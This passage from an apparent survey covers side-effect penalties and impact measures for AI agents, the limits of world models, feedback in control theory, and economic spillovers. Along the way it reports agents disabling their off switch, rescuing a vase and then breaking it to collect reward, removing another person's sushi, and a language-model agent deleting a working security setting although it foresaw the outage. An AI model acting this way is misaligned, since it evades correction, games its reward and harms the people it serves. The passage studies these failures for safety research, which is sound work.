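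| Position of the crate | Squares it can still occupy | Penalty d |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 0 |
| Middle of a wall | 3 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |
| Corner | 1 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for clearing the centre and an extra 0.1 for putting the crate in a corner. If β = 1, the wall scores 0.33 and the corner 0.21, so the robot chooses the wall. If β = 0.3, the wall scores 0.80 and the corner 0.83, so it chooses the corner. If β = 2, both scores are negative and the robot leaves the crate alone.

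An older measure depends only on whether the agent can still restore the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for both the wall and the corner, so the robot would never prefer the wall. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to an agent that gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but should remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for a is

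(1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing.

In the room with the crate, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for getting the crate to one place: the top right corner, the bottom right corner or the middle of the left wall. Pushing the crate to the right wall rules out only the left-wall goal, so the penalty is 1/3. Pushing it on into the bottom right corner also rules out the top right goal, so the total penalty rises to 2/3. With nine goals, one for each square, the totals would be 6/9 and 8/9, the same as with relative reachability.

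Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent may also avoid making improvements people would want.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals but found that five were enough. They argue that so few suffice because the agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. A robot that breaks a machine in a factory, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve. If these abilities were unrelated, they say, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects".

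### Choosing the baseline

The starting state is an obvious baseline, but it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot's task does not involve the sushi, but the robot takes the dish off the belt because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten it. Agents with either of the newer measures did this when the baseline was the starting state.

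Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids the problem but creates another. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a side effect for as long as it exists. In the experiments, agents penalized for moving the vase took it off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break. By the same logic, an AI that had prevented a power cut would have a reason to cause one later.

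The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to break it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses this baseline. The comparison must include later effects, however, because a vase the robot has just put on a moving belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

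Doing nothing can be disastrous. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an AI driver judged against that baseline would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of following the road instead, but note that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline and a perfect model for looking ahead, passed all five tests. A version without a model disabled its off switch because it missed the delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing.

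### Locking every feature that nobody has released

Under a penalty, an agent can still cause side effects if the reward is large enough. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses a strict rule instead. It describes the world by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent is told that it may change some features and must not change others. It must leave all the rest unchanged unless a person says it may change them.

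To find the best plan under this rule, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less, and let r(s, a) be the reward. The agent solves

maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

subject to x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

A further constraint keeps x consistent with how the world changes. This method is the closest in this section to a formal safety specification, because a verifier can check the statement "no locked feature ever changes". Nobody has to tune a weight, either.

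The rule may leave only slow plans, or none, so the agent can ask a person for permission to change particular features. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to reach a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve opening doors or moving boxes. The algorithm first discards features that the best plan would never change, whatever the person answered. It then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the agent could lose by asking that question instead of another.

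Suppose the safe route takes 4 minutes, moving a box would cut it to 2, and crossing the carpet would cut it to 1. If the robot asks about the carpet but is only allowed to move the box, it loses 2 minutes. If it asks about the box but is only allowed to cross the carpet, it loses 3, so it asks about the carpet. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) studied cases where the agent knows no safe plan, and looked for a way to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

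Because the rule compares every feature with its initial value, it has the same fault as the starting-state baseline. If somebody else opens a locked door, the new state breaks the rule even though the agent did nothing. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the complete model of its environment. The rule would keep household bills locked until somebody gave permission if the model behind the charging plan listed them, but it can't lock a feature that the model leaves out.

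### The SafeLife experiments

The grid worlds in these tests had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and its actions can set off long chains of effects. At the time, impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like this one.

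In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in the SafeLife environment. The agent was rewarded for building grey cells or removing red ones, and the reward did not depend on green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The researchers used a single auxiliary goal and did not design it by hand. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarize each view of the grid as one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty. In most tasks, the researchers compared this agent after five million steps with one trained by the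 same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The method reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by only a quarter in one. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state protected green cells better in two of the tasks where little changed by itself. When new cells appeared at random, agents with that penalty usually wandered and earned no reward.

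More auxiliary goals had helped in the earlier grid worlds, but unexpectedly, using four or eight did not bring the same improvement here. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving. The main comparison scored agents in the environments they had trained in, but in a separate test with a new environment for every episode, agents with the penalty still caused fewer side effects than agents without it.

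### Newer work

Some recent work changes how an agent weighs impact against its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks low impact and three other safety objectives strictly above task reward, so the agent cannot accept more impact in exchange for doing better at its task. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability of violating any of the safety properties, which holds even if the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight of a similar penalty during use, so that the rate of observed violations settles at or below a chosen target.

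*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key loses almost nothing by this measure, even though people without a key can no longer use the room. In the paper's alternative, a constraint on harm to the people the agent affects takes priority over the agent's own objective.

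Side effects are still a problem for current AI agents. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests language-model agents on 365 tasks in which somebody may wrongly blame work that is already correct. In one case, a manager blames a working security certificate setting for a fault. The agent recognizes that deleting the setting would disable secure connections to the site, but deletes it anyway and causes an outage. A penalty for side effects could help here, because the agent had predicted the damage.

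### Whether the measure can reflect what the model omits

An agent that computes side-effect penalties inside a world model compares the model's predictions for an action with its predictions for doing nothing. If the model omits a variable, the agent does not predict damage to it. Two actions with the same predicted results get the same penalty, whatever auxiliary goals the designer chooses.

Suppose the grid operator can either announce an hour of cheap electricity or have software stagger when electric cars charge. The cheap hour would make 80% of the cars charge at once and overload the grid, while staggering would not. If the model predicts the same load for both plans, even a million auxiliary goals would not distinguish them, because the agent would evaluate every goal with the same predictions.

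Supporters can reply that a broad enough set of goals will correlate with the omitted variables. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on a similar idea when they include the air pressure in Dhaka among their variables, and Turner and colleagues found that using random goals protected things that were not part of any of those goals. The reply is partly right, because many omitted variables change only when something in the model changes.

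In the room with the crate, suppose one wall has an air vent that supplies the room next door, and the model does not include it. If β = 2, the robot leaves the crate alone and the vent stays clear. If β = 1, the robot pushes the crate against one of the four walls, all of which carry the same penalty. If it picks a wall at random, it blocks the vent a quarter of the time. The penalty makes blocking the vent less likely by discouraging pushes in general, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid the wall with the vent.

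The reply is weaker for messages and plans. A robot mostly affects a room by moving things, and the model can include their positions. A published plan affects people because they read it, and their reading it may change very little in the model.

SafeLife does not settle whether a general limit on side effects would protect things the agent cannot observe. The reward left out the green cells, but the agent could see those around it, and the network that produced the auxiliary goal learned from the same views. To test the limit on unobserved things, researchers would have to hide the green cells from both the agent and the network. In 2019, Turner and colleagues only speculated that a few relevant goals would also make an agent cautious when it could see just part of its environment.

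*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments because those measures depend on observing states. Nayebi addresses part of this problem by basing the penalty on the agent's beliefs about things it cannot see. A robot could then account for the chance that a closed crate contains glass, if its model has a variable for the crate's contents.

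An agent could also learn the auxiliary values from experience, without a model. After one overload, it might learn that publishing a cheap hour makes every goal that needs electricity harder to achieve. But the operator wants to avoid the first overload, and the agent would never learn about higher household bills if it did not observe them.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives an example of this situation, in which an agent pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because its model does not represent this as a problem. The paper proposes that the agent learn from a user's feedback, or that somebody change the surroundings, for instance by moving the rug, but both remedies depend on a person who knows about the rug.

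Armstrong and Levinstein also note that when an AI's output is a message, a strict limit on side effects might force it to stay silent, because even the news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy or later AI research. They suggest excluding the message's effects from the penalty by having the AI compare the world in which it sent the message with one in which a random device happened to send the same message. This discourages the AI from influencing the world in other ways, but they say it does not make the message safe. If a random device had published the cheap hour, the cars would still have charged together, so the overload would occur in both worlds and add nothing to the penalty.

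### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's current programme includes a related idea. As an example of a safety specification, Ammann suggests a cap on how likely some harm may be, measured "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". One way to write this is

P(H | a) − P(H | ∅) ≤ δ,

where H is the harmful outcome, a is the output and δ is the largest increase in risk that people will accept.

Ammann's wording limits harm rather than change, so it allows an AI to make large improvements. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that research on side effects usually treats the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance. Ammann's wording is closer to treating it as a standard. But it requires somebody to define H, which a general limit on change was supposed to make unnecessary.

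The comparison cancels some modelling errors. Suppose the model puts the chance of an overload at 1% without the charging plan and 1.2% with it. If the modeller left out heatwaves, which add two percentage points to both figures, the difference is still 0.2 points. The error from leaving out a returning effect does not cancel, because the effect occurs only if the operator uses the plan. If the cheap hour makes an overload almost certain, the true difference is nearly 99 points, but the model still gives 0.2.

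The bound also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If an AI already runs the grid and switching it off would probably cause a blackout, P(H | ∅) is close to 1 and almost any plan passes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. The charging plan would then be compared with what the human operator would have done. But the operator might also have published a cheap hour, and then the overload would not count against the plan.

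## When leaving a variable out does no harm to the proof

Cautious models, limits on an AI's outputs and penalties for side effects all rely on a division between the variables in the world model and everything else. In the charging example, the modeller included the chargers but left out the owners' response to prices, which turned out to be a mistake. The first disagreement among views on verified outputs is whether a modeller can have a principled way to know in advance which variables will not matter.

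### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists have discussed this question since the 1950s. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage set out what became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. A person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes.

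Taken literally, Savage's theory would require people to plan their whole lives at once, with a separate state for every way the world could turn out. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) quotes the proverbs Savage used to explain the issue, "Look before you leap" for his theory and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposing view. Savage knew that nobody can plan for everything, so he proposed that people apply the theory to a small world, a simplified description in which each state stands for many more detailed ones. For example, a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl with five good ones needs only two states, a good egg and a rotten one.

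Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though modern Bayesians often treat the theory as the rational way to make any choice.

A more detailed description of the world may reverse a verdict even if the original reasoning contained no error. Suppose the grid operator can save £100,000 by publishing a cheap hour instead of installing software that staggers the charging. In a small world that contains only the cost of the two plans, the cheap hour is better. Now suppose we split this world into two states, one in which owners would respond to a published price and overload the grid, at a cost of £10 million, and one in which they would ignore the price. If the first state has a probability of 10%, the expected cost of an overload is £1 million, and the cheap hour is £900,000 worse than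 staggering.

The states here describe what owners would do if the operator published a price. In Savage's sense, a state does not depend on the act, so "40% of the cars charge at once" could not be a state: the share depends partly on the operator's plan. The charging model treated it as a fixed fact about the world.

According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992), Savage's axioms justify maximizing expected utility when a person models every uncertainty explicitly, but they do not by themselves justify it in a small world.

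The philosopher James Joyce responded to the problem in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) by arguing that anyone who relies on a small world is committed to the view that a complete analysis would give the same verdict. He also defended a form of expected utility theory that gives the same verdict at every level of detail, as long as the value of each coarse outcome is the weighted average of the values of the finer outcomes it covers. In the example, "the operator publishes a cheap hour" would then have a value of minus £900,000 compared with staggering, and the small world would give the right answer even though it leaves out the owners. But the operator could not calculate that value without considering how owners might respond, so Joyce's condition explains what a good small world is like without helping anyone recognize one.

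Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, drew a more modest conclusion. He stressed that people construct small worlds, and he described an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a real decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes other arguments are better. A safety proof can be read similarly, as an argument that compares the real grid with the one in the model. This reading fits the charging proof well, which was valid but relied on a poor comparison.

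Whether a small world is adequate also depends on the decision. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) look for conditions under which a person's limited description of the world is adequate for assessing a given decision, when that person's awareness grows over time. A model that leaves out how owners respond to prices may be adequate for a plan that staggers charging by software but not for one that offers a cheap hour. So a modeller who has checked what the model can leave out for one kind of plan has to check again when an AI proposes another kind.

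### Two conditions for a safety proof

A safety proof only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not rank every outcome as Savage's theory does. This makes it possible to state exactly when leaving out a variable is harmless.

As before, x stands for the modelled variables, u for the omitted ones and a for the output, and m(x, a) is the set of values that the model allows for the next x. Let h(x, u) be the amount of harm in a given state of the world. A modeller can safely leave out u if two conditions hold:

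- **Containment.** Whatever u is, the next x stays within what the model allows: f(x, u, a) lies in m(x, a) for every u.
- **No hidden harm.** Nothing that matters to safety depends on u beyond x: h(x, u) = h(x, u′) for any two values u and u′.

Containment, the requirement behind the sound abstractions discussed earlier, rules out returning effects. Under containment, u can still change x, but only in ways the model allows for. The condition on hidden harm rules out outside effects, because if harm depends only on x, a specification in terms of x can cover all of it.

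Either condition can hold without the other. A lock that lets at most 57,142 chargers run at once ensures containment for the number of cars charging, whatever the owners do. It has no effect on the electricity bills of households without cars, so if those bills matter to safety, there is still hidden harm. Conversely, a modeller may list everything anyone cares about and still misjudge how owners respond to a price.

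Satisfying one condition can make the other harder to satisfy. To remove the hidden harm, the modeller could move household bills from u into x. The model would then need a range for bills that holds regardless of fuel prices, the weather and the other variables still left out. Adding a variable because it matters means also accounting for whatever influences it.

The conditions also require different kinds of judgement. Engineers can investigate whether the load stays within a range, but whether a higher bill counts as harm is partly a question of values. People can therefore disagree about where a boundary belongs even when there are sound engineering reasons for it.

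### Why only containment shows up in the modelled variables

An operator can test containment by run-time monitoring, which means recording x at every step and checking whether the load ever leaves the range that the model allows. A single violation disproves containment. A record with no violations is weaker evidence, because it covers only the values of u that occurred during the recording. If the chance of a violation is the same every day and the days are independent, 1,000 days without one indicate, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 0.3% a day. Both assumptions can fail once owners get used to a new tariff.

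No record of x can reveal hidden harm. Take two cities with exactly the same load at every moment. In one, the charging plan raises the bills of households without cars by £60 a year, and in the other it doesn't. Any test that uses only the load is a function

T(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ),

and it must give the same result in both cities because its inputs are the same. More frequent readings or better statistics would not help. Somebody has to look at the bills, or the households have to complain.

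### How much feedback a proof can bear

In practice, containment often fails by a small margin. For example, a model may be slightly wrong about the load, and the error may grow as people react to it. Control engineers have studied how strong such a reaction can be before it becomes dangerous.

Their main tool is the small-gain theorem, which the engineer George Zames published in 1966. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. When two systems form a loop, each feeding its output to the other, the theorem guarantees that a limited disturbance has a limited effect if the product of their gains is less than 1.

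The reasoning is short. Let d be the size of the original disturbance, e the size of the total error and g the product of the two gains. The total is at most the original disturbance plus whatever comes back round the loop:

e ≤ d + g × e, so e ≤ d / (1 − g) if g < 1.

In the charging plan, the predicted peak of 780 MW is 120 MW below the grid's limit, so a prediction that is 60 MW too low is harmless by itself. But suppose an app shows owners how full the grid is, and some plug in early because they fear that the operator will pause the chargers. Their cars add to the load, the app shows a fuller grid, and more owners plug in.

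If each extra megawatt leads 50 more owners to start charging at 7 kW, they add 0.35 MW, so g is 0.35. The 60 MW error then grows to 60 + 21 + 7.35 + … MW, or about 92 MW. If each extra megawatt leads 100 more owners to start charging, g is 0.7 and the error grows to 200 MW.

| Gain g | Total error | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 MW | 840 MW |
| 0.35 | 92 MW | 872 MW |
| 0.5 | 120 MW | 900 MW |
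| 0.7 | 200 MW | 980 MW |
| 1 | Grows until every car is charging | 1,200 MW |

The plan is safe only if 60 / (1 − g) is at most 120, so g can be at most 0.5. If the gain is between 0.5 and 1, the loop is stable, but the error settles above the grid's limit. For an initial error E and a margin M, the largest safe gain is 1 − E/M. Halving the initial error to 30 MW would raise the largest safe gain to 0.75.

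The operator can leave owners out of the model without knowing who they are or why they plug in early. One reliable upper limit on their overall reaction is enough. The theorem also applies when the reaction is irregular or changes over time, as long as the gain never exceeds the limit.

A reliable limit is hard to find, however. Reactions through different omitted variables can add up, so ten with a gain of 0.06 each may total 0.6, although none looks worth modelling on its own. Reactions can also have thresholds. If owners ignore the app until the grid is 95% full and then all plug in together, a trial on quiet evenings would greatly underestimate the gain.

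The theorem covers how an error is amplified, but some returning effects are too large from the start. The cheap hour added 280 MW at once, more than the whole margin, so the plan would have failed even with a gain of zero.

In other cases the theorem is too pessimistic because it doesn't account for the direction of the feedback. If a higher load raises the price and owners respond by charging less, each response might cancel half of the change before it. The 60 MW error would then shrink to 60 − 30 + 15 − … = 40 MW. This helps only if owners respond in time. If they react to yesterday's price, they may cut back when the load is already low and resume charging when it is high. Engineers call this a phase shift, and it contributed to a well-known failure of proved controllers.

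### Adaptive controllers with valid proofs

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs so that the machine it controls behaves like a chosen reference model. Around 1980, several research groups proved that such controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed an upper limit on the machine's complexity and exact knowledge of its relative degree, which roughly describes how directly the machine responds to a command.

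Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) argued in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that no physical machine meets these assumptions, because every machine has some fast internal behaviour that engineers leave out of the model. They considered it futile to try to model all of it.

They simulated a simple machine that responds to commands over about one second. To this they added a strongly damped component that settles about 15 times faster, which the controller's design did not take into account. An engineer would normally consider such a component unimportant. The researchers then tried different commands and disturbances:

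| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation at 16.1 radians per second | None | Unstable |
| Oscillation at 8 radians per second | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Oscillation at 16.1 radians per second | Unstable |
| Constant | Oscillation at 8 radians per second | Unstable after a long drift |
| Zero | Constant | Unstable after a longer drift |

The cause was a part of the controller with infinite gain. The controller multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the products over time to adjust its settings. If the two signals oscillate together, their product is positive on average, so the sum keeps growing. At 16.1 radians per second, the machine's response also lagged by half a cycle, so corrections reinforced the error. The system became unstable once the gain around the loop exceeded 1.

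The slow failures are more relevant to monitoring. With a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the machine's output appeared to settle into a small, regular error while one of the controller's settings drifted until the controller became unstable. Someone who watched only the output would have seen little reason for concern until shortly before the failure. Smaller disturbances only delayed the failure, and halving the disturbance made it take about four times as long.

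Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the published methods in practice, though they did not claim to have found a mistake in the proofs. They asked how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave part of the answer in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command contains too little information to determine the controller's settings, so they can drift. He suggested checking whether the signals are informative enough and, if not, adding small test signals or switching off the adaptation. He compared this to the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Several practical systems already took similar precautions.

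Rohrs and colleagues warned that test signals must be strong at low frequencies, because the signals in their own unstable examples would have counted as informative by the usual measure. They recommended using adaptive controllers only with a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

Control theorists also changed the controllers themselves. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović added a "leak" that constantly pulls the settings back, which prevents unlimited drift but makes the controller somewhat less accurate. Rohrs and Åström later worked together, with Stein, on the problem their exchange had raised, in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985). Much later, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, still described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem. Their solution confines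 the settings to a fixed region and applies to linear systems whose internal state the controller can measure.

These remedies mostly limit what the controller can do, and they leave the model of the machine incomplete. A grid operator could take the same approach with an AI that revises the charging plan every night in response to the previous day's load. The operator could cap how much the plan changes from one night to the next, which would limit the gain on the AI's side of the loop however the owners respond. The cap would not help with a single revision that is harmful in itself.

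### The chance of getting through n steps

The small-gain theorem limits the size of an error, whereas the discount that Dalrymple and colleagues apply to their guarantees accounts for the chance that an error happens at all. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, the discount is (1 − ε)ⁿ, because each step multiplies the chance of having avoided an error so far by at least 1 − ε.

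With an error chance of 0.001 a step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is about 90%. It falls to about 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.005% for 10,000. To have a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, the operator would need an error chance of about 1 in 19,500 a step.

The bound depends heavily on the length of a step. A 0.001 chance of a modelling error per day lowers it to 37% after almost three years, while the same chance per minute does so in less than 17 hours. The bound is pessimistic in one way, because it counts every modelling error as a failure, even though many errors would leave the load far below the limit.

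In another way it may be too optimistic, since a returning effect can raise ε while the output is in use. Suppose the error chance starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.00001 at every step as owners learn to exploit the tariff. Each increase would be hard to notice, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error would be about 0.2%, compared with 37% if the error chance stayed at 0.001.

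Confirming an ε of 0.001 a day with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive days without an error, or more than eight years.

### Where the error remains in verified world models

A world model written as a program avoids one source of accumulating error. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* compares such programs with a language model that predicts each next state directly. The researchers wrote the rules for three small simulated worlds, including a hospital queue and a software team's backlog. The programs reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, and the language model reproduced none.

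The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ describes the language model's predictions reasonably well, because each step brings a new chance of a mistake. It doesn't describe the program's predictions, because a program whose rules are right for every state the world can reach stays right for any number of steps, while a program with a wrong rule is wrong every time that rule applies. Suppose a rule is wrong in one state out of 1,000. A plan that moved through states at random would have about a 37% chance of avoiding that state for 1,000 steps, but a plan that relied on the faulty rule would lead directly to it.

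The checks in that work can accept faulty rules. A program had to run without errors and meet certain declared conditions in a set of test cases, and sometimes a second AI model also reviewed it. The checks accepted every program written by a small model with 3 billion parameters, but none of those programs matched the true rules in all cases. A "verified" program was therefore consistent with the declared conditions but not necessarily true of the world.

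Proofs about learned models have the same weakness. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plays unfamiliar computer games, works out their rules and writes them in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The researchers altered two levels of one game so that winning took at least 19 units of a limited budget in one level and 36 in the other, then set each budget one unit too low. Over six runs, the system had to discover the rules and prove that nobody could win.

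The system produced a valid proof in all six runs, but two of the proofs gave the wrong minimum cost. One gave 20 instead of 19 because the learned rules left out a way of collecting fuel. The other gave 47 instead of 36 because the system had attributed a failed shot to limited range, when the real cause was the terrain. Both levels were still impossible within the budgets set. But if the budget had been 19, the first model would have supported a proof that the level was impossible even though a player could win it.

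Pan and colleagues then told the system only that its minimum for winning was too high. It went back to the game, found the faulty rules and proved the correct minimum in both cases. In a separate test, the researchers planted a false rule in a model and asked an AI to find a case where the model's prediction was wrong. The AI succeeded in 29 of 42 attempts when it had a list of the rules that a proof depended on, and in 16 of 42 without the list. These results give some support to the claim that explicit assumptions make errors easier to find, at least when someone can go back and test them in the world.

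The paper also suggests a less strict form of containment. For a proof that winning is impossible, a model only has to reproduce each of the easiest ways of winning, step by step, rather than allow everything that can happen in the game. Pan and colleagues call such a model a "sufficient cover". If we replace "winning" with "overloading the grid", a safety proof would hold in reality as long as the model contained all the easiest routes to an overload, even if it left out many other things that owners do. The charging model failed even this weaker test because it lacked the route through the published price.

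The researchers checked the proofs against the real game by using the game's own program to examine every move possible within the budget. Five of the six proofs could be extended to the real game. Nobody has a program like that for car owners. The researchers also didn't have to worry about hidden harm, because the game's rules completely define what counts as winning.

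## How people and prices respond to an optimized plan

People respond to a plan partly according to what they expect from it. The second disagreement about verified outputs is over how large these responses are. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a new tax or benefit changes wages, prices and habits that were stable before. They use the term "spillover" for a policy's effect on people or prices it did not target. Field experiments have found some spillovers that do serious harm, some that help people, and some too small to matter.

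### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the way economists used statistical models to compare policies. The models had the form

y′ = F(y, x, θ, e)

where y is the state of the economy now, y′ its state in the next period, x the government's policy and e a random shock. The numbers in θ come from past data, and one of them might be the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists kept θ fixed and tried different values of x.

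Lucas objected that θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the rule behind the policy, the equation should be

y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), e).

A policy change then affects the economy through both x and θ. In the charging example, the 40% share is part of θ, and the plan changed it.

A model with a fixed θ can still forecast well while the policy stays the same. Lucas thought the economic models of his day forecast well, but argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies.

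He illustrated the size of the error with a tax credit for firms that buy machines. This version uses invented prices but keeps his rates of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% a year for wear. A machine costs £100 before any credit. After a year, the firm values what is left of it at the price of a new machine, minus any credit available then.

| Credit this year | Credit next year | Price paid | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
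|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | £100 | £85.00 | £29.00 |
| 10% | 10% | £90 | £76.50 | £26.10 |
| None | 20% chance of 10% | £100 | £83.30 | £30.70 |
| 10% | None | £90 | £85.00 | £17.60 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost of using the machine by £2.90 a year. If the credit instead lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average, its arrival lowers the cost by £13.10, from £30.70 to £17.60, so firms hurry to buy while it lasts. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so a forecast of the rise that treats the credit as permanent is too low by a factor of about 4.5. The factor approaches 7 if the credit almost always disappears after a year and almost always returns the year after that. Lucas added that the factor would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

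These figures come from a calculation, not from observed firms. Some Keynesian economists tested whether shifts of this kind explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and generally looked for other explanations. Lucas expected most people to adapt slowly, so he thought the problem only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. His argument gives a good reason to expect θ to move, but how far it moves in a given case has to be measured.

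Lucas thought economists could estimate how people respond to policy when a government follows a stable rule that people understand, but not when it makes a series of unannounced decisions with no pattern. If an AI invented a new kind of tariff every night, the grid operator could not estimate how people would respond either. The operator would learn more by verifying one rule for setting tariffs, publishing it and keeping to it.

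### Jobs found at other people's expense

An ordinary experiment compares people who receive help with people who don't. If the help harms those who don't receive it, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment to measure such harm from a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They first randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose who would get the offer within each market.

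People in the areas with a share of 0% had no competitors in the programme, and the researchers called them a super control group. Comparing them with people in the other areas who received no offer measures displacement, meaning jobs that participants got at others' expense.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of job seekers find a stable job when nobody gets help. When half of them get help, the rate is 23% for those with help and 18% for those without. An ordinary experiment would compare these two groups and report a benefit of 5 percentage points. But compared with when nobody got help, the rate rose by only 3 points for those with help and fell by 2 for those without, so the overall rate rose by half a point.

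After eight months, young people in the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. The gains did not last, and they came partly from displacing eligible people who had not been offered a place. This displacement was greatest in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

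Even this design could miss some of the losses. In *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), a presentation of the experiment, the researchers ask whether they defined the labour market correctly, since young graduates may also compete with older or less educated people. Anyone in those groups who lost a job to a participant would not appear among the eligible job seekers, so the measured losses depend on which groups the experiment includes.

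Whether displacement is a returning or an outside effect depends on the specification. If the specification requires participants to find jobs faster, displacement harms other people but leaves the specification true. If it requires total unemployment in the area to fall, displacement can make it false.

### Food prices and child growth in the Philippines

Markets can also pass harm on to people who never compete with a programme's recipients. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized evaluation of a Philippine scheme that pays cash to poor households. Among children whose families did not qualify, stunting (being very short for one's age) rose by 11 percentage points, or 34%, which implies an increase from about 32% to about 43%. The effect was still present two and a half years after the scheme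 began.

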